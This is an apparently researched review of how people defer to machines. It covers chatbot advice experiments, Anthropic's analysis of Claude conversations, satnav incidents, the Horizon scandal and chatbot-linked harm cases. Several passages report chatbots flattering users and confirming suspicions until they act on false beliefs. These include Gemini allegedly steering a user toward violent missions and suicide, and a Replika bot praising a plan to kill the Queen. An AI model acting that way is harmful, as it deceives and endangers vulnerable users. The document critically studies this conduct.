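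The study can't show whether people follow good advice more readily than bad, because nearly all the advice was harmless. Reviewers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter removed these before anyone saw them. A high reported rate of following mostly sensible advice is much less alarming than accepting 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers.

### When the outcome is money

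*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did rather than asking them about it later. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

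People rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It wrote about eight times as many words and was more likely to give reasons. But people who had talked to it pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after no conversation. None of the differences in pledges was statistically significant. The evidence that pledges were the same with the chatbot as with no conversation was weak, though, so the chatbot could have lowered them by a few pounds.

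The chatbot mostly went along with what people already wanted, endorsing the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

This is one way to reconcile the unchanged donations with the 75.6% following rate in the British study. People can truthfully say they followed advice that matched what they already meant to do. In such cases the chatbot provides reassurance or an excuse, and the following rate is little evidence that the chatbot can change behaviour.

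### Moral advice

People often say they don't want moral advice from a machine, but it can still change their answers to moral questions. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice about everyday choices between helping themselves and helping others. An AI wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but the advice persuaded them equally whichever source they thought it had. In the experiments with workplace supervisors, by contrast, people followed a human's ethical directions more closely than an AI's. People have less reason to treat a human and an AI differently when the adviser has no power over their career.

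In a second experiment, participants first used a chatbot that gave either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of this advice did not affect how much the chatbot's later moral advice persuaded them. This differs from Dietvorst's result and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to a source because of its record.

Landes and colleagues then showed each participant a recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons, or no reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, which suggests that people were deferring to the recommendation instead of weighing the argument for it. But absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The researchers conclude that people judge each response individually and accept it if it seems good enough. People who judge advice this way could reject ridiculous advice but still accept bad advice that sounds plausible.

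Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that people accepted advice about a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with an argument. This was true whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The published version, *Justification optional*, reports a sample of 1,269 people. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people use the chatbot partly to avoid having to choose, and a human adviser would do just as well, though a chatbot is easier to reach.

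Reasons did matter in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, which adapted a design by Solomon Asch. In the 1950s Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in a group give it. The new experiment involved 165 people in Russia, including a control group that heard no other answers. The rest faced 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, the answers they heard before giving their own went against what the researchers expected most participants to believe.

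One group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. Another group heard a single answer from a robotic voice they believed was an AI's. A third heard the same kind of voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On a score where lower numbers meant more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not.

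This is weak evidence that an AI that gives reasons is as influential as a human majority. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The score is also confusing, because Venerina and colleagues describe it as the distance from answers derived from the control group, and a low score would then normally mean less conformity.

The difference was clearer when participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. People often pretended to agree with other humans but had little need to pretend with a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" This result fits the view that Milgram's participants obeyed partly to avoid embarrassment.

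The researchers infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. They may be right, but they did not record what each person thought beforehand.

Reasons may have mattered here because the AI's answers seemed wrong to most participants. Several people who heard no reasons assumed the system needed more training. In a closely balanced dilemma, either answer looks acceptable, so a recommendation without reasons may be enough. People may want an explanation before they take a surprising recommendation seriously. No experiment has tested this idea directly, but it would also explain why an absurd explanation could be worse than none.

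### Longer use, higher stakes and better models

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while many people use the same chatbot for months. The longest, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), lasted five days and had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Participants reported being more willing to take its advice as the days passed, though the daily increase was small. They also came to see it as more competent and felt closer to it. After five days they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

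Personalisation had a different effect here than in the British study. People with a personalised model were at first less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed intrusive. One of the two personalised models had no information about its users on the first day, so its instructions may have put people off more than its knowledge of them. Willingness then grew faster among people whose model had details from a questionnaire than among those with an ordinary model. Akbulut and colleagues asked about willingness just after each conversation, while Luettgau's team asked about behaviour weeks later, so the results don't directly conflict.

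Nobody in these experiments had much to lose. A wrong answer to a puzzle cost at most 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery, and the moral dilemmas were imaginary. The British participants discussed real problems, but the researchers protected them from harmful advice. People might check the advice more carefully before risking their savings, or less carefully if they were frightened and had nobody else to ask.

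The models in these experiments also differed from the best ones of late 2026. Luettgau and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Shaw and Nave used it too, and deliberately made it wrong half the time on puzzles that current models almost always solve. In their first experiment, people who consulted the model adopted about 80% of its wrong answers. At that rate, people would adopt about 40 wrong answers in 100 consultations. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would adopt fewer than two.

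People might behave differently with a more reliable model, however. The cockpit research suggests that people stop looking for mistakes when a system seldom makes them. Users of a very reliable model could therefore accept nearly all of its errors, which would bring their selectivity close to zero, and still end up with far fewer wrong answers than Shaw and Nave's participants. Whether this would be a mistake depends on how much harm the remaining errors do. Testing how people respond to such a model without planting errors would be expensive, because researchers would need about 5,000 consultations to observe 100 wrong answers from a model that fails 2% of the time.

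## How people treat automated direction in everyday use

In the experiments on advice, researchers chose the questions, knew the right answers and counted every refusal. In everyday use, people bring their own problems and have more to lose, but nobody records most of what they do with the answers. The best evidence about everyday use comes from chat logs, news reports and a public inquiry, and each covers only some of the people who received a direction.

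### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The largest record comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer site from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations for them. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

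Three of the scales rated how far a conversation could harm the user's judgment by leaving them with false beliefs, replacing their own view of what is right or important, or making personal decisions for them, such as what to say to a partner. The last of these harms was rated severe only if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. A separate scale rated how far the user treated Claude as an authority.

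These ratings measure only the potential for harm because the researchers could not see what users did next or what they valued. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may have decided weeks ago and only want help with the wording, or may be letting the chatbot decide, and the two conversations could look much alike. Sharma and colleagues also point out that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients defer to good doctors.

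The table gives rates from Anthropic's summary of the study, and applies the severe rates to the whole sample.

| What the model rated | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,150 |
| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 710 |
| Outsourced personal decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 |
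| Treating the AI as a master or guru | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 | about 385 |

Severe cases are rare as a share of all conversations, but that share doesn't measure how often people follow a chatbot's directions. It also includes conversations about software, roughly 40% of the total, where the researchers found almost no cause for concern. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

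The figures count conversations rather than people, so one person who returns every day for instructions could account for several severe cases. Because the model judged each conversation separately, someone who depends on Claude just as heavily but asks one small question at a time might never have a conversation rated severe.

The ratings also contain errors. When the researchers checked 50 conversations, the model's ratings matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, but 50 conversations are too few to show how often the model wrongly rates a conversation as severe. If it did so for one in every 1,000 conversations that passed the filter, it would produce about 110 false cases, a large share of the 250 for personal decisions. In a separate check, the filter erred in the other direction, discarding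 about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

The figure of 385 for users who treated Claude as a master or guru is probably too high. Some of the conversations the model flagged were role-play, some contained only a joking code comment such as "Problem solved, my master", and in others the user wanted Claude to call *them* "Master". The most common role users gave Claude was expert or mentor.

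### Messages sent word for word

The researchers also had the model describe groups of similar conversations, because the ratings don't show what following Claude looked like in practice. In one group, users asked Claude what to say to someone they were attracted to. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude supplied exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes and then came back for the next one.

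These users followed nearly every direction they were given, but they had come wanting to be told what to do. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how often people follow advice when they only wanted an opinion.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting something they had done on Claude's advice. They found signs of harmful actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and of harmful false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages written or coached by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives. Many senders regretted it immediately, and some recipients blocked or rejected them. The model's description of these cases includes phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which illustrate what users wrote but may not be anyone's exact words.

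The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much of the regret was due to Claude.

Most users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret. Some ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. The beliefs usually began with a suspicion the user described. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for these judgments and usually accepted them with little argument. This resembles the donation experiment, in which ChatGPT endorsed most people's existing plans. Agreement can still do harm, because a suspicion that friends would have laughed at may grow when a source that sounds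 knowledgeable confirms it.

Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. This fits the clinical finding that patients more often obey voices they rank above themselves. However, the same model used the same text to rate both the user's attitude and the harm, so one rating could have influenced the other.

### Why the rate rose, and why users liked it

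Sharma and colleagues looked for changes between late 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer than most others. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The researchers do not claim to know why. The rise began soon after Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could rule out a shift to more personal topics as the only cause, because the rate also rose within those topics.

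Better models could have raised the share of worrying conversations without any change in how people treat them. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 50 are complaints about mistakes in code. If a better model prevents 40 of those complaints, 5 of the remaining 60 conversations are worrying, so the share rises from 5% to about 8%.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. They gave lower ratings than average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, but this is partly circular because the model identified those cases by expressions of regret. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average.

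The researchers suggest that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, but they could equally reflect a desire to hear that one is right. A confident answer that contradicts the user should please someone who wants to defer but not someone who wants agreement, and thumbs ratings alone can't distinguish the two motives.

The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often this happened, so on this test, such training would neither correct the problem nor make it much worse.

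### Drivers who followed the device

People have followed satellite navigation for much longer than they have followed chatbots, and its mistakes are easier to recognise. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, searched English-language news published since 2010 for serious incidents involving navigation devices. They found 158, in which 52 people died. Ninety were crashes, 31 left people stuck or stranded, and 25 were long detours. In the rest, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed.

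Some of these drivers clearly deferred to the device. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". Among incidents whose reports gave enough information to tell, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. Such drivers have less local knowledge to check a route against, though people also use navigation more away from home.

Many of the deaths may have had nothing to do with following directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Looking at the device instead of the road is dangerous whether or not the driver trusts its directions.

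In other cases the direction was wrong in a way the driver could not easily have known. Among the cases where Lin and colleagues could identify a technical cause, 53% involved missing or incorrect details about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge. One man driving at night was told to turn right and turned onto a railway line beside the entrance to a motorway. The mistake was understandable, but he then drove about 10 kilometres along the track. He jumped out before a train destroyed his car.

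The 158 incidents can't show how often drivers follow bad directions, because a driver who sees a flooded road and turns round doesn't make the news. Newspapers also prefer to report deaths and unusual events. Lin and colleagues found that 57% of the crashes they collected involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in American police data, and took this as a sign that navigation causes unusual kinds of crash. Some of the difference may instead reflect newspapers' choices, since they are more likely to run a satnav story about a lorry wedged under a bridge than one about an ordinary collision. The count also leaves out crashes in which nobody survived to explain what the device had displayed, and the lives that navigation has saved.

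Later research funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) describes less dramatic cases. According to SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street in the town of Herisau keep getting stuck on a steep gravel trail closed to vehicles, because drivers follow their devices instead of the signs. A visible warning therefore does not always stop people, but the residents who complain notice the drivers who get stuck more than those who read the sign and leave.

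### An officer who rejected the warning

The best-known refusal to follow a machine took place in a Soviet bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new network of early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. No missiles arrived. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the glare of rocket engines.

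In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would have taken several minutes to come within range. He said he had been far from certain.

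Petrov overrode the system, rejecting its output and acting on his own judgment. He could do this without distrusting computers in general, because he compared the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy and the satellites, and it fitted a fault better than an attack. Few people are as well placed to check a system's output. The woman who drove into the swamp didn't know the area and had no second instrument to consult. Some of the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alarm in a simulator had other instruments but still accepted the warning.

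Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and the people above him might have doubted the warning too, so popular accounts go too far when they say that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

But the decision about the alarm was his to make. When British sub-postmasters realised that a computer was wrong, they had no such power.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for it.

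Some of those losses never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could show false losses. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the system could be wrong. Yet for years the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute sub-postmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales for theft, false accounting and fraud. Other authorities brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Williams writes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for losses. Some went to prison or became bankrupt, and some are said to have killed themselves. About 10,000 people were eligible for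 compensation when he published his report.

Efforts to put this right are still under way. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), a 2024 law has overturned 611 convictions, and victims had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have identified 53 people of interest and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but may miss that date by up to five years without more staff.

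The sub-postmasters who used the Post Office's Horizon system did not trust it blindly, though people often cite it as an example of blind trust in computers. They began complaining about false figures almost as soon as the Post Office installed the system. In 2019, after about 555 of them had sued, the High Court accepted their main arguments. A sub-postmaster who paid £2,000 to cover a loss she did not believe was real was giving in to the Post Office, which could enforce her contract or prosecute her, rather than deferring to Horizon.

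The employees who knew about the faults were using the computer's output against other people, not deferring to it. Some investigators and managers may have believed the figures, but it is too early to say how many, because Williams has left the detailed evidence about who knew what to later volumes. He plans to publish these together, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry must first give the people it criticises a chance to respond.

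### The presumption that computers work

The law helped the Post Office get its figures accepted in court. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts in England and Wales presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces this to a 1999 Act, passed the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. Before then, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly.

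Because of the presumption, sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge a figure, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Without those records, they could see that the money didn't add up but couldn't tell why.

The fact that a computer nearly always works can be a poor reason to convict someone. When theft is rare, even rare software errors can account for many of the apparent thefts. Suppose that 10,000 branches each submit one set of accounts a month. If the software wrongly reports a loss in one of every 10,000 accounts, and one in every 10,000 sub-postmasters steals each month, there will be an average of one false loss and one theft a month. The software is right about 99.99% of the accounts, yet half the people it implicates are innocent.

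The presumption also fits AI badly. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the government's consultation, argues that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated because many parts of the criminal justice system now use software whose outputs are only probabilities. A face-matching program that is right 95% of the time can be working as designed when it picks out the wrong person, so proof that it was "operating correctly" would do little to help an innocent suspect.

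The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption and accepted responses until April 2025. In September 2026 its website still listed it as a closed call for evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

### When an organisation defers for you

The drivers and the sub-postmasters show two ways a machine's output can control what people do. In personal deference, people defer to a machine in their own affairs, as the driver in the swamp did. In institutional deference, an organisation treats the output as settled and imposes it on someone else, who may have to comply even when certain that the machine is wrong.

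Drivers and organisations also have different incentives. A driver who follows a bad route suffers for it, so has a reason to be more careful next time. When Horizon reported a false loss, the sub-postmaster paid, so the Post Office had much less reason to look for the fault. An organisation can also use a machine's output as an excuse, as families did with a diviner's verdict, whether or not it believes the output.

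Personal and institutional deference can occur together, as when an investigator who trusts the software prosecutes someone who doesn't. But evidence of one is not evidence of the other. We can infer little from Horizon about whether a person at home will believe a chatbot, or from the Claude conversations about whether an employer will let its staff challenge an automated decision.

Measures that make individuals less deferential may therefore do nothing about an organisation's deference. In the experiments with a faulty chatbot, payment and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers. But a sub-postmaster who had already rejected Horizon's answer needed access to its error records and a hearing before someone willing to overrule it.

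## People who acted on what a chatbot told them

The Post Office could prosecute sub-postmasters who rejected Horizon's figures. Chatbot users face no such threat, but some have reportedly put themselves in danger by doing what a chatbot told them, or found encouragement for a crime in its replies.

Two cases are documented well enough to examine closely. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after what his family describes as weeks of manipulation by Google's chatbot, Gemini. No court has yet tested the claims about his case. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after three weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and a judge has made findings about him.

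### The Gavalas lawsuit

Gavalas's father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. According to the complaint, as described in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans, and started to confide in it while going through a difficult divorce. Gizmodo adds that he asked whether Google's $250-a-month plan would give him "true AI companionship". Gemini allegedly encouraged him to upgrade, and he did on 15 August.

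The complaint alleges that the conversations changed within days. Gemini allegedly claimed to be deflecting asteroids from Earth, and when Gavalas asked whether this was role play, it said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Over the following weeks, it allegedly addressed him as its husband, warned him that federal agents were watching his house and described his father as a foreign asset. When he sent it a photo of a car's number plate, it allegedly replied that the car belonged to the agents and that they had followed him home.

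On 29 September, according to the complaint, Gavalas drove to a storage facility near Miami airport with knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly directed him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage an accident that would destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he went home. On 1 October it allegedly sent him back to fetch a medical mannequin and gave him a code for the door. When the code did not work, Gemini allegedly told him that the mission had been compromised and he should withdraw. The complaint says it then presented death as the only way for the two of them to be together. Gavalas wrote several times that he was afraid before he died on 2 October.

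Google says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, though its models are not perfect. It also says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, does not think giving a hotline number was adequate. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* that he looks forward to Google telling a jury it was enough after weeks of building a delusional world.

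The Wall Street Journal read chat transcripts that support parts of both accounts. According to its report, which To Vima republished, Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model taking part in fictional role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but each time the story resumed. On the last day they talked, it urged him on, and later, in their final conversation, directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times.

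These transcripts make it hard to accept, as worded, the complaint's claim that "no self-harm detection was triggered" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But the complaint also alleges that Gavalas's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google. The more damaging allegation is that Google neither restricted his account nor had anyone step in after those flags.

If the complaint is accurate, events contradicted the story at least twice, when the truck did not appear and when the door code did not work. In the COMMAND trial, therapists used failures like these to show patients that a voice was weak. But Gavalas's chatbot allegedly explained the failed code away, much as Nongqawuse explained why the dead had not risen. Edelson also argues that the real addresses made the story more convincing, because Gavalas could drive to a building and find it there.

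He was also under strain from his divorce and a domestic violence charge, to which he had pleaded not guilty. His father knew of no mental health problems, though an illness could have gone unnoticed.

Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), it argued that the family's claims concern what the chatbot wrote, not how Google designed it. American law on defective products developed around physical goods, and Google says that applying it to words and ideas would raise problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the latest reported step, Google filed a reply supporting its motion in July, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). The motion is about whether the law allows such a claim, so a ruling for Google would leave the factual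 dispute unresolved.

Settlements also leave the facts undecided. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, agreed to settle several lawsuits brought by parents. Other cases are still in dispute, including one in which the heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026).

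### Chail at Windsor Castle

Shortly after eight on Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Chail, a 19-year-old in a metal mask, walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told the officer, "I am here to kill the Queen." Chail later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842.

Chail had made his chatbot companion on Replika and named it Sarai. Some news reports gave the impression that it talked him into the attack. The best evidence is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), in which the judge set out the order of events after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence.

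| Date in 2021 | What Chail did |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Formed the plan, by his own later account, and applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get close to the royal family |
| September | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow |
| 2 December | Joined Replika and created Sarai |
| 5 December | Told Sarai he was an assassin |
| 17 December | Told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen |
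| 22 December | Asked Sarai whether he could act earlier than planned, and booked a train to Windsor |
| 25 December | Entered the castle grounds |

Chail had his plan before he joined Replika. He bought the crossbow 23 days before joining, and Hilliard was sure he had applied for some of the jobs with the killing in mind. Dating the plan to early 2021 relies largely on what Chail told a psychiatrist two years later, but the purchase and the internet searches don't depend on his account.

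The chatbot encouraged Chail once he revealed his purpose. RTÉ reports that it answered "that's very wise" and told him he could do it even if the Queen was at Windsor. On 22 December it reassured him about acting early. None of these replies was a command, and Chail said the beings he thought of as angels, including the chatbot, Sarai, had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate anyone. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist for the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions. Chail said the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big part of his motivation. So the chatbot may have made him more likely to go through with the plan, or to do so that week, although he had been looking into the royal family's Christmas since September.

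Sarai may also have helped to stop him. In February 2022 Chail told police that, while hiding in the grounds, he had remembered Sarai's message that his purpose was to live, and had decided to give himself up. The chat log contains that message, dated 11 December, and Hilliard accepted the explanation. But it is less certain because Chail told a nurse on the day of his arrest, and doctors the next day, that his purpose was to kill the Queen. He may have changed his mind in the grounds and been too ill to say so clearly, or Sarai's message may have become important to him only later.

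The chatbot was also only part of what he meant by Sarai. He told doctors that he had heard a woman's voice since childhood, after sexual abuse, and that he believed she and the app were the same person. His journal describes another, confident voice telling him that his target would be where he had planned, whereas Sarai had said it would be at a castle. He went to the castle, but he could have learned from the news that the Queen was spending Christmas there. More than a month after his arrest, when he was no longer using the app, he told staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, that three male figures had gone and only Sarai remained. She disappeared after he began taking antipsychotic medication.

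Two psychiatrists thought Chail was psychotic at the time of the offence, and a third, Blackwood, disagreed. The judge, Hilliard, sided with the two, but he found that the psychosis began no earlier than September 2021 and that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in Broadmoor, with five more on licence. The case is poor evidence that a chatbot can give someone the idea of killing, but better evidence that one will praise the idea when a user brings it up.

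### Reports from clinics

Doctors have also begun to publish cases of delusions in chatbot users. Delusions are false beliefs that a person holds on to despite clear evidence against them, and some call the condition "AI psychosis". Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, treat it as a working idea, not an established diagnosis. That seems right, since their review had to rely on media accounts, court documents and a recent collection of cases.

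*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department. For a week she had had cold symptoms and bouts of confusion, had behaved strangely, and had not slept at all. She had grand ideas about herself and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had given her false information about another young person's feelings for her, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

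The messages began long before the week when she was obviously ill, so the chatbot could have contributed to her illness. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and an infection can cause confusion and hallucinations, which is one reason doctors ran extensive physical tests. Several days without sleep can also bring on psychotic symptoms.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour became increasingly disturbed over a week. His doctors attributed his mania to drugs. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradicts the medical advice he had received. The chatbot is unlikely to have caused his illness, but it could have made it harder to treat.

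The largest set of transcripts comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines the chat logs of 19 people. All had come forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, or had been in touch with the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. Some were referred by journalists who had looked into the events. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. That is a sensible way to study how delusional conversations develop, but it cannot show how often they happen.

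Nobody has a good figure for how often chatbots contribute to psychosis. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Chow that we don't know nearly enough about how common such crises are. Anthropic's ratings of Claude conversations can't provide a figure, because they don't show who became ill.

Even a reliable count of psychotic users would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and one in 5,000 would develop psychosis in a given year with or without it. That is 20,000 users a year. Many of them would discuss their delusions with the chatbot, and their families would later find the messages. Alarming transcripts would therefore turn up regularly even if chatbots had no effect on who becomes ill.

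### How agreement could build a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that such psychosis starts when a vulnerable user talks to a chatbot that is sycophantic and hallucinates. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with users and flatter them, and a chatbot hallucinates when it states invented things as fact. Tong and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop between the user and the chatbot.

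The number plate in the Gavalas complaint shows how such a loop could work:

1. The user brings a suspicion, in this case that the car outside belongs to someone watching him.
2. The chatbot agrees, allegedly telling Gavalas that his instincts were correct.
3. It adds details the user did not supply, such as a search of a register and a link to the "Miami operation".
4. The user takes the details as independent confirmation and mentions them as facts in later messages.
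5. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, which now contains those facts.

A hallucinating patient supplies both sides of such an exchange. A chatbot user gets the details from outside, and they can look like evidence.

A numerical example shows the danger of the fourth step. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. He asks a well-informed friend, who is four times as likely to say yes if they are spying as if they are not. A yes should raise his estimate to 50%, because odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 4, become 1 to 1. A chatbot that agrees whether or not they are spying gives him no evidence, so his estimate should stay at 20%. But if he treats each of its replies as he would the friend's, three replies will raise his estimate to 50%, then 80%, then 94%.

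Some evidence supports the separate steps. The donation experiment and the Claude conversations both showed chatbots agreeing with what users already thought. Bogen points out that Google made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025, and says that safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer. That would help a story carry over from one day to the next. Researchers have not shown that the whole loop can make a healthy person psychotic. Tong and colleagues present their account of the loop as a hypothesis for others to test.

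### Whether the illness came first

A sceptic would say that chatbots mostly supply material for an illness already under way. People with psychosis have long found messages in whatever was around them. Deanna Laney took what her toddler was playing with as orders from God, and Chail heard voices in the static of his car radio, which nobody blames for his illness. On this view, a patient who had never used a chatbot would have become just as ill, with a delusion about something else.

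Chail and the man with drug-induced mania fit this view fairly well. By Hilliard's dating, Chail could have been psychotic for up to three months before he started using Sarai, and the chatbot took on the role of a voice he already knew. Gavalas fits less well, if the complaint is accurate, because he had no known history of illness and first used the chatbot for shopping. But no one has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and someone who is becoming ill may well start to confide in a chatbot. The months of messages in Aquilina's case could likewise be a cause of the girl's illness or an early sign of it.

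The sceptic's argument is stronger on who becomes ill than on what they do next. Unlike radio static, a chatbot can name a storage facility, supply a door code or dispute what a doctor says. Of two equally deluded people, the one given an address and a deadline would be in more danger. The clinical studies of voices support this, since what patients did depended partly on what the voice commanded. So even if chatbots caused no psychosis, their replies could affect how many psychotic people get hurt.

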